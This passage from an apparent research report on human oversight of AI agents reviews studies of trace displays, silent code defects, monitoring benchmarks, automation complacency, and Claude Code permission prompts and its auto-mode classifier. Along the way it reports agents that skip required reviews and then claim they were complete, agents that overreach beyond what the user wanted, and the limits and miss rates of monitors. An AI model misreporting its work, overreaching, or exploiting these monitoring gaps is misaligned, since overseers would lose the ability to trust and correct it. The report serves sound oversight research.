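| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per judgement | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when the person missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

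People caught the same number of errors with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. They worked about 5% faster overall and 15% faster when they found an error. At the overall rate, a supervisor who checked 100 answers would save 19 minutes out of nearly six and a half hours.

With only 12 participants, though, the saving in time could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the effects on accuracy, time and overall confidence all include zero. The interval for confidence when people missed an error just excludes zero, so the best-supported effect of the new display is that it made people more confident in their wrong judgements.

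The test may have understated the benefit of a better display. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task again themselves, which would help them catch errors with either display. Several said they wouldn't do that in everyday life. On the other hand, the researchers wrote the requirements, assumptions and links by hand. A commercial product would have to generate them automatically and might do it less well.

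Older research on explanations gives little reason to expect more. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite extensive work in which explaining an AI system's behaviour often failed to improve people's understanding, their decisions or their judgement of when to rely on the system. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Dragan's robots did improve performance, but their motion only had to convey a goal, while a supervisor also has to judge whether a long piece of work is correct.

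### Defects behind a clean result

Programmers can read and run an agent's code, so it should be easier to check than most agent work. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each of 36 participants six short Python tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automated checks in two. In the other two, it passed the checks but contained a defect. The researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read or edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

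They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high after a failure as after a success (4.12 against 4.30 in the first round of tasks, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second).

One task was to calculate a member's balance from a list of charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it. The researchers tracked how far the participant got in each attempt towards a test that would expose the error.

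| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the required automated ones | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In 29 of the 43 failures, they never checked for a risk specific to the task. For instance, they reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work. In five others, they produced evidence that exposed the defect but misread it. A clearer display of test results might have helped with those five, but most of the other failures had no revealing result to display.

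A trace would therefore help more if it listed what the tests had not covered. One participant found a defect by noticing that the supplied example did not include the same word in both upper and lower case. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could highlight untested requirements, but they have not tested the idea. Such highlighting would resemble the list of assumptions that participants in the trace studies praised.

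Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the difference must be repair time. Even so, a display that shortens reviews could do harm if people save time by skipping the test that would reveal a defect.

Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked may be more useful than asking how confident they are. Participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. A rating was informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, because people used the scale differently.

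Practice and feedback also seem to help. After the first round, participants saw which of their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. Skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. A record that an expert can understand may therefore reassure a novice just as much, even if the novice can't use it.

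The tasks were short, and participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the planted defects, depending on the task. The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor guide to how often programmers miss defects at work. The weak link between confidence and success is more likely to hold there, because the trace studies found something similar with different people and tasks.

### Choices the agent never pointed out

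Some decisions a supervisor most needs to know about are not errors. For example, it may be reasonable for an agent to drop incomplete records from a data set, but the remaining records could represent a different group of people. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can find such decisions and point a user to the evidence. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, uses software projects and has three parts with 100 examples each.

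In the first part, the researchers deleted several requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitoring model had to find the rules that the code followed but the documentation no longer stated. In the second, they made five changes to each program that contradicted its documentation but left the existing tests passing. One change replaced exact matching of answers with a looser comparison, which changed what an evaluation score meant. The third part used real sessions in which a user had objected to something a coding agent did. The model saw only the record before the objection and had to identify the decision the user objected to.

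They tested eight models, first with the ordinary code or record and then with a reorganised version. A fixed program produced the reorganised version without using a language model. For real sessions, it grouped each user request with the actions that followed and the agent's report on them. Every piece of evidence kept an identifier and its original position, so a reader could trace it back.

With the ordinary record, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the real sessions. The reorganised record raised every model's score, to between 37% and 61%. But models didn't always understand the evidence they found. On the altered programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changes rose from 0.46 to 0.67, while its score for explaining them stayed at 0.60.

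Sun and colleagues found that three models, on average, cited the right evidence in 67% of the shortest third of real sessions but only 42% of the longest third. Reorganising the record raised the figure for the longest third by 11 percentage points. It therefore helped with the records where a human reader would need help most, although the benchmark didn't measure human time or accuracy.

A monitor that raises too many alarms also wastes attention. In a separate test, three models classified 100 sessions by whether each contained a decision worth raising with the user. Half of the sessions did. The share is probably lower in everyday work, so the table applies the measured rates to 100 sessions, ten of which contain such a decision.

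| Monitoring model | Record | Decisions caught, out of 10 | Sessions flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Ordinary | 4.6 | 37 |
| GLM-5.3 | Reorganised | 5.4 | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | Ordinary | 5.0 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | Reorganised | 5.8 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Ordinary | 9.0 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Reorganised | 9.4 | 85 |

With GLM-5.3 and the reorganised record, a supervisor who opened the 20 flagged sessions would see 5.4 of the ten decisions on average, compared with two if the 20 sessions were picked at random. GPT-5.6 Luna misses few decisions, but it flags so many sessions that it saves the supervisor almost no work. Even the best of these monitors would either miss nearly half the decisions or require the supervisor to open most of the sessions.

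The researchers also built the method into Codex and ran five research tasks with and without it. One task was to choose a threshold for a classifier, but the plan didn't establish whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. Without the monitor, Codex didn't ask the user and chose the threshold that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% and cut recall from 100% to 33%. With the monitor, Codex asked, and the user knowingly made the same choice to favor accuracy. Codex raised the important issue in all five monitored runs and in none of the others. Each task had only one run of each kind, so these results illustrate the method but don't measure its effect.

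### When the record is wrong

A record can be easy to read and still be false. In the first trace study, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log listed three items in the cart, but the browser had added only two. The participant believed the log, and a more readable one would have made the mistake more convincing.

Agents also misreport their own checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Smyth and colleagues in which coding agents skipped files they had to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. In more than half of all runs, therefore, a supervisor who relied on the closing message would have had no reason to doubt that the review was complete.

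The final answer may not come from an agent at all. In 25 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the system, and the surrounding software then printed an answer that no agent had produced. Human reviewers had blamed 21 of those failures on an agent that carried out the work, rather than on the coordinating agent whose request the filter blocked.

One answer to this objection is to link every claim to evidence that the agent didn't write, such as a tool result, a changed file or a screenshot. A link from the pizza log to the cart would have shown that an item was missing. In another of the Codex tasks, an agent's checks of an online service had passed, but the monitor looked at the underlying records and found only a reused response from an earlier request. It reported that the live connection had not been verified.

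Links help only if they lead to the right evidence and people follow them. The best models in AgentMonBench cited none of the expected evidence in 39% of the real sessions. In the second trace study, participants sometimes accepted a wrong answer because supporting evidence was present, and several didn't look at all the screenshots behind a claim. The display in the third study also repeated the agent's mistakes, giving a green tick to any requirement that the trace wrongly described as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the extra confidence.

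Evidence of what an agent did also can't show that it did enough. One participant in the third study said they could check particular facts, but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have. To check that, a supervisor needs a list of the places the agent searched and some independent idea of where else the answer might be.

Checking a few links at random will usually reveal that a record contains many false claims, but it will probably miss a single false one. Suppose a report makes 20 linked claims and the supervisor opens five of the links at random. If five claims are false, the supervisor has an 81% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 25%. A supervisor with time for five links should therefore start with the claims that would do the most damage if they were false.

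## Why people miss failures in consistent systems

A supervisor who checks a predictable agent less often saves attention, but the saving counts only if the skipped checks would not have caught anything important. That condition is premise 3, and psychologists have tested versions of it for decades with people who monitor automated equipment. Bainbridge (1983), an engineering psychologist writing about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them, since designers usually leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Later researchers called one of these problems complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than is warranted and so missing its failures.

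### A cockpit with one automated task

Most of this research builds on an experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in the paper's two experiments, which used a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main one, each participant had three jobs: using a joystick to keep the aircraft inside a rectangle on the screen, pumping fuel between tanks to replace what the engines burned, and watching four engine gauges. When a gauge showed an abnormal value, an automated system usually reset it. When the system failed to, the participant had ten seconds to notice and correct the gauge by hand.

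Participants flew four 30-minute sessions, with 16 gauge malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The system always corrected 14 of the 16 for some participants and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. People caught 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The two constant groups did about equally badly, so the average rates give a rough count of the failures each kind of system let through in two hours:

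| Automated system | Malfunctions it corrected | Its failures in two hours | Failures people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 87.5% | 24 | about 16 |
| Constant, low reliability | 56% | 84 | about 56 |
| Alternating between the two | 72% on average | 54 | about 10 |

The alternating system failed more than twice as often as the constant, highly reliable one, yet people missed fewer of its failures in total. An organisation that replaced the alternating system with the constant one would have fewer failures, but a larger number would go uncorrected.

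When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the joystick and fuel tasks, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied. People therefore missed failures because other work competed for their attention, not because the failures were hard to see. This weakens the argument that predictable agents save attention, because supervisors who can look away from an agent will usually turn to something else.

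### What stayed constant

In this experiment, a "constant" system succeeded at the same rate in each ten-minute period. The malfunctions it missed could vary, and participants had no way to tell which ones it would miss. If every malfunction counts as a repeat of the same task, the formula for outcome consistency gives the highly reliable system (2 × 0.875 − 1)², or 0.56, and the less reliable one only 0.02. By this measure, the less reliable system was almost as inconsistent as a system can be, yet people still missed most of its failures.

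The result therefore has little bearing on agents that repeat the same steps or fail on the same tasks. Such an agent might be easier to monitor if its supervisor has learned which tasks it fails on, as some of Marvin's users did on the assembly line. The result is more relevant to agents with a steady track record. Between updates, an agent's failure rate on a given kind of work probably stays about the same, and the supervisor sees a long run of successes with an occasional failure that looks like a success from the outside.

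The time limit also makes the experiment different from reviewing finished work. A gauge failure disappeared after ten seconds, but a faulty program or report is still there the next day, so a reviewer can't miss it just by glancing away. The experiment is a better model of watching an agent while it runs, or of answering its permission prompts in the middle of other work. Supervisors of agents can also look at a failure without recognising it, which the cockpit volunteers couldn't. Anyone who looked at a failed gauge could see that it was wrong, but most people who examined code with a silent defect didn't recognise the defect.

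### Later experiments

Two failures every ten minutes is a high rate for aircraft equipment. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People with several tasks were more likely to miss the failure than people who only watched the gauges, and more likely to miss it late in the session than early. Someone supervising an AI agent that rarely fails is in much the same position.

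Bagheri and Jamieson, two engineers at the University of Toronto, repeated the 1993 experiment in 2004 with 24 participants. They copied the original as closely as they could, and added an eye tracker and questions about trust. Nobody told participants when they had missed a failure. People with the constant, highly reliable system again caught the smallest share of failures. The rarity of failures doesn't fully explain this, because users of the alternating system caught significantly more in the blocks where it failed just as rarely.

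Eye tracking showed that people with the constant, highly reliable system went longer between looks at the gauges. Across all participants, people who left longer gaps tended to catch fewer failures (correlation −0.57). The gaps grew during the first three ten-minute blocks but shortened from the fourth block on, whereas steadily increasing complacency would have kept lengthening them. People's trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups, but with only six people in each group, the test had roughly a 30% chance of finding a real difference.

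The replication differed from the original in that people with the constant, less reliable system did about as well as those with the alternating one. In 1993 they had done as badly as those with the constant, more reliable one. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected a difference in procedure that the original description didn't mention, but the groups were small enough that chance could also explain it. If the 2004 result is right, consistency makes people miss failures mainly when the system is also very reliable. The agents most likely to be given less supervision would then be the ones whose failures people are most likely to miss.

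A larger study found no such pattern. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They detected about the same share of failures on each display and divided their gaze fairly evenly among them. The researchers concluded that people who monitor several systems tend to trust or distrust them as a group. A person supervising three agents might therefore watch the most reliable one as closely as the least reliable. That would protect against complacency about the most reliable agent, but it would also lose the saving described in premise 2.

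Participants in that study were also about two and a half times as likely to overlook a problem the automation had missed as to overlook a false alarm, which at least draws attention. Similarly, an agent's unnecessary question annoys its supervisor but is easy to recognize as unnecessary, while the supervisor gets no sign when the agent should have asked and didn't.

Earlier findings on cars are also mixed, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the car did part of the driving, and others didn't.

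Expertise doesn't reliably prevent complacency. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also confirmed the 1993 finding that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The programmers in the silent-defect study did improve, but after feedback that ordinary supervision rarely provides.

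### Handing over more of the job

A predictable agent may also lead an organisation to delegate more work. A team that trusts an agent to suggest edits may let it make them, and later let it release the software. Researchers call this an increase in the degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more at a given stage of a task or takes over a later stage, such as choosing an action rather than analysing information.

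*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. In routine conditions, more automation improved the joint performance of people and machines and tended to reduce workload. But when the automation failed, a higher degree of automation led to worse performance and left people with a poorer grasp of what was going on. These problems were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. AI agents are well past that point, because they are designed to choose their own actions and usually carry them out.

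This trade-off could cancel the benefit of fewer failures. Suppose an agent that drafts changes fails in 4% of tasks, and its supervisor needs 30 minutes to fix each failure. A more predictable agent that also releases the changes fails in 2% of tasks, but its supervisor has lost track of the system and needs 90 minutes to fix each one. Repair time then rises from 120 to 180 minutes per 100 tasks, despite half as many failures.

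Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results of this kind can predict performance in a complex workplace. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree, and that researchers should draw their principles from studies of complex settings instead of extrapolating from simple ones. The objection has some force here, because a flight simulation with three tasks is very different from a software team with a shared codebase, automated tests and colleagues who also notice when something breaks. The tests and colleagues may catch what the supervisor misses, but they may also give the supervisor another reason not to look.

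### Rare failures

People can also miss failures in plain view because failures are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also stopped searching each image sooner when tools were rare.

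Improving an agent still reduces the number of missed failures at these rates. In 1,000 tasks, an agent that fails half the time produces 500 failures, of which the reviewer misses 35. An agent that fails once in a hundred tasks produces 10, of which the reviewer misses 3. But this report defines monitoring cost for a given share of failures caught, and that share has dropped from 93% to 70%. Having two people review every task independently would raise it to 91% but take twice as much attention. The two reviewers would tend to miss the same obscure failures, so the actual share would probably be lower than 91%.

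Such a shift is partly reasonable. Suppose a missed failure is as bad as a false alarm. If half of all tasks contain a failure, a reviewer should reject work whenever the evidence favours failure, however slightly. If only one task in a hundred contains a failure, they should reject work only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely under failure as under success. They will then miss more of the subtle failures, even if they are alert and careful. The threshold should return to its old level if a missed failure is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which is quite possible when an agent can delete a database. But people may set their threshold by how often they meet failures and forget how much harm a failure does.

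An agent can help with this if its confidence separates its good work from its bad. The agent in the earlier example flagged 20 tasks as doubtful, and eight of them (40%) were failures, compared with 10% of all its tasks. If reviewers behave like Wolfe's volunteers, they will be more alert when checking the flagged tasks. But the same sorting makes the unflagged tasks harder to review well, since only two of those 80 are failures. Reading code takes longer than searching a picture and relies on different skills, so the effect could be quite different in size for people reviewing an agent's code.

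### Watching is tiring

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that watching a screen where almost nothing happens is harder than it may seem. People who watch for rare signals for a long time rate the work as highly demanding and report more stress afterwards. As the watch goes on, they get worse at detecting signals and blood flow in their brains slows down. Blood flow stays level in people who look at the same display with nothing to detect.

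Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, goes further and argues that people cannot sustain perfect attention, even in theory. If so, no amount of selection or motivation will produce a supervisor who can watch an agent continuously and miss nothing, and job designs that depend on such a person will eventually fail.

Vigilance research also shows that minutes are a poor measure of how demanding monitoring is. An hour spent watching a nearly faultless agent may be harder than an hour spent correcting a bad one, and the supervisor will probably catch less in the last ten minutes of watching than in the first ten. Making failures rarer doesn't make the watching any easier. A predictable agent eases the strain only if the supervisor can stop watching altogether, either for known periods or until a signal calls them back.

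The near-perfect detection by people with only the gauges to watch doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a gauge failure was easy to see and stayed on the screen for up to ten seconds. Classic vigilance tasks use signals that are brief and hard to see.

### When looking less is the right policy

Missing a failure doesn't prove carelessness. Moray and Inagaki (2000) pointed out in *Attention and Complacency* that even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some events, since they can look at only one place at a time. On their account, complacency means looking less often than the best policy would require, so counting misses can't show that someone was complacent.

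They also objected that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", although bad design may be at fault. The aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance quotes this passage in *Complacency*, which also discusses how accident investigators use the term. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents involving track workers going back to 2005 and classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them. A category that broad may be a convenient label that doesn't explain the accidents.

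In one of those cases, in May 2015, a team near Doncaster walked back from their place of work while trains were still running. Nothing happened, so after lunch they did it again and had a near miss. The team called this complacency. The word seems fair here, because a single safe walk was very weak evidence that the next would be safe, just as a few good results are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. It would be much less fair to use the word for a supervisor who skipped a check after 3,000 clean results.

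In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to settle the question for the flight simulation by working out the best way to divide attention between the tasks and assigning a penalty for departing from it. The best policy was the same however reliable the automation was. This is surprising, because in the inspection-interval model a lower failure rate always justifies longer gaps between inspections.

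The ten-second limit offers a likely explanation. Suppose that failures arrive at rate *r* and stay visible for *w* seconds, that catching one is worth *V*, and that each look costs *c*. Someone who looks every *T* seconds, where *T* is at least *w*, catches a share *w*/*T* of the failures. The net gain is

gain per second = *rV* × *w*/*T* − *c*/*T* = (*rVw* − *c*)/*T*

If *rVw* is greater than *c*, the gain is largest when *T* equals *w*, its shortest useful value. If *rVw* is less than *c*, every look loses value, so the best policy is never to look. The failure rate affects which policy is right, but a slight improvement in reliability never makes it best to look slightly less often.

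In the 1993 set-up, the highly reliable system failed twice in 600 seconds, so a person checking it every ten seconds would make 30 checks per failure. Checking that often is worthwhile only if catching a failure is worth more than the effort of 30 checks. For the less reliable system, which failed seven times, the threshold is about nine checks.

| Value of catching one failure | Best policy, 87.5% reliable system | Best policy, 56% reliable system |
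|---|---|---|
| 5 looks | Never look | Never look |
| 20 looks | Never look | Look every 10 seconds |
| 50 looks | Look every 10 seconds | Look every 10 seconds |

Detection rates alone can't show whether participants checked the reliable gauges too rarely, because that depends on how many looks a caught failure was worth. If it was worth 20, a participant who ignored those gauges and missed every failure was behaving optimally. If it was worth 50, a participant who caught a third of the failures was looking about a third as often as they should have, assuming they spaced their looks evenly and recognised every failure they saw. The three tasks in the simulation were equally important, but that doesn't determine how many looks a failure was worth.

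When Bagheri and Jamieson applied their own model to the eye-tracking data, the people with constant, highly reliable automation had the least efficient pattern of looking. Their efficiency improved over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson took as evidence against complacency. These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. The participants looked in the wrong places too often, which is the failing that matters to anyone who depends on them, but their monitoring was not getting worse.

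The same logic applies when an organisation has only an hour to reverse an agent's payments. The organisation has to decide whether the payments justify hourly checks or should go unchecked.

### What would settle the question

To find out whether a supervisor of agents is complacent, an organisation would need to record when the supervisor opens a trace or a result and how long they spend on it. It would also need to assign a value to the supervisor's time, based on what else they could be doing, and to the loss from each kind of failure. It could then calculate the best checking schedule and compare the supervisor's behaviour with it. A supervisor who checks less than the schedule requires, and loses more as a result, is complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense. If the supervisor's checking matches the schedule, the misses are an expected result of a sensible policy, and the way to reduce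 them is to change the agent or add other safeguards.

Records of attention have a limit, however, because someone can look carefully and still be wrong. At the Lisbon air traffic control centre, a software incompatibility once made the radar show an aircraft in the wrong place for 21 minutes. The controller noticed that something was off. He asked the pilot to confirm the aircraft's identity, and later its heading, which was 203 degrees while the radar showed 226. He then checked the aircraft's identification code against the paper flight strip and with the flight data section, and it was correct both times. After ruling out every human error he could think of, he accepted the radar picture. When the pilot reported a collision warning, the controller saw no conflict on the screen but cleared the aircraft to descend anyway, which brought it into conflict with another aircraft.

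This controller would have scored perfectly on an eye-tracking measure of attention. He missed the failure because all his later checks tested for human error and none tested the radar. A supervisor who suspects an agent's report but checks it only against the agent's own log can miss a failure in the same way. To measure complacency properly, researchers therefore need to estimate separately how often people recognise a failure when they look at it. The most direct way to do this is to show them some known failures.

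### Remedies and what they cost

Giving people back the automated job for a while seems to help them notice failures. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used the same flight simulation over three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been detecting too few failures did so, and a control group kept the automation throughout. All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups with a manual period caught significantly more failures after it than before, and the improvement lasted through the blocks that followed.

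*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats having people do the job by hand as a remedy well established in experiments. But when Farrell and Lewandowsky proposed their computer model in 2000, psychologists had no strong theory of why it works. Doing the job by hand may remind people what a failure looks like, or it may just get them used to looking at the gauges again.

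Manual work takes up a lot of time when people supervise agents. The volunteers spent a ninth of their time on it. A supervisor who did the same would do about 11 of every 100 tasks by hand, which is 11 hours of work if each task takes an hour. The flags in the example of the two agents saved only six hours per 100 tasks. Manual work would have to be much less frequent to be worthwhile, and nobody has tested how little is enough for people who supervise agents. Giving it only to supervisors who are missing failures, as in the second group, would reduce the hours, but the organisation first has to know who they are.

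To find out how often reviewers catch an agent's failures, an organisation could add known defects to some of the agent's finished tasks, record whether reviewers notice them, and remove any that get through. Airport scanners already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards.

The planted failures would also make failures less rare. If an agent fails in 10 of 1,000 tasks and reviewers miss failures at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found, they catch 7 of the 10. Adding 100 tasks with planted failures raises the share of faulty tasks to 10%, and reviewers then catch 8.4 of the 10 real failures. At six minutes a review, the added tasks take ten hours, or about seven hours for each extra failure caught. A second reviewer for all 1,000 tasks would raise the catch to 9.1 of the 10 but take 100 hours, or about 48 hours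 for each extra failure. On these figures, planting takes much less time per extra failure caught, and it would take even less if the organisation put the defects into tasks already due for review. Both results depend on whether rates from a picture-search experiment hold for reviews of agents' work.

A small number of planted failures gives only a rough measure. If a supervisor catches 16 of 20, their true detection rate could be between about 56% and 94%. The planted failures also have to resemble the agent's own, because someone who catches every planted spelling mistake may still miss a calculation that ignores refunds. Because a person has to invent them, planted failures can't show how supervisors would respond to a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

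The most literal way to apply the 1993 result would be to vary an agent's reliability on purpose, but few organisations would accept worse work for part of each day to keep their staff alert. The remaining option is to remove the supervisor's competing tasks, which worked almost perfectly in the simulation but takes up all of the supervisor's attention.

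## How users of coding agents approve and interrupt

Experiments show what people miss when a researcher sets the task, while coding agent software records approvals and interruptions by people doing their own work. These records show how often people step in, but not how closely they looked before approving or which failures they let through.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Claude Code originally required approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could turn on full auto-approval instead. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

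Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. The study counts a turn as one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

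This is plausible, but interruptions are an imprecise measure of monitoring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people gave the agent missing technical context or a correction in 32%. They stopped the agent in another 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% they already had enough help, in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. If the same shares apply to experienced users, those users corrected the agent or gave it missing context in only about 3% of turns.

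Claude Code also paused on its own to ask for clarification, and did this more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing credentials (12%) and seeking approval (11%). People therefore supervise partly by answering questions, although tests suggest that agents often fail to ask when they should.

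Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. If people checked most often where failures were most likely, they would probably be more involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also take on more of the complex tasks.

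The best evidence of a real reduction in human monitoring comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and counting interventions doesn't measure attention, since someone can read every line of an agent's work without intervening.

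### Permission prompts and plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. The high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect supervisor would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless and suited the task.

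Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This rate is only loosely comparable to the rate for permission prompts, since users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. But a plan also gives people more to judge, because it describes the whole job in ordinary language before work begins, while a permission prompt shows a single command in the middle of a task. Supervisors may therefore use their attention better on a few decisions about plans than on dozens about commands.

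Approving a good plan doesn't guarantee good work. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. If the agent departs from the plan, a supervisor who relies on the plan alone won't notice.

Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which is almost the same as allowing any command. 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that people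 have not turned off.

### Planted dangerous commands

Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers to find out whether people read permission prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

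The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published figures are enough to reconstruct how often the two agreed:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

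Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught just 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so human review added even less protection than its low overall success rate suggests.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue, habit or the rarity of dangerous commands could explain the decline. But Anthropic does not report choosing the position of the planted command at random. People who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth, so some of the decline may reflect differences between people rather than changes in each person.

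Answering every prompt can be a poor use of attention, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. A supervisor who detects 13.6% of dangerous commands would spend about ten hours answering 7,350 prompts for each one they catch. At a detection rate of 5%, it would take 28 hours.

People might do better at work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and so had less reason to be careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and promotes auto mode as a way to let agents run longer and produce more. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest changes in the setting to reverse, at least for commands this obviously dangerous.

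### An automated check in place of a person

Auto mode examines only some actions. As Anthropic described the original version, it automatically allows edits to files inside the project and actions that only read information. It also follows users' own rules, except those broad enough to allow almost any command. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to block the action.

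The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier considers the same information again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
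|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces wrongly blocked actions from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, but it lets more dangerous actions through. Because there were only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic withheld the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. Adding the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. An agent could still persuade a human supervisor who relies on its account of its work.

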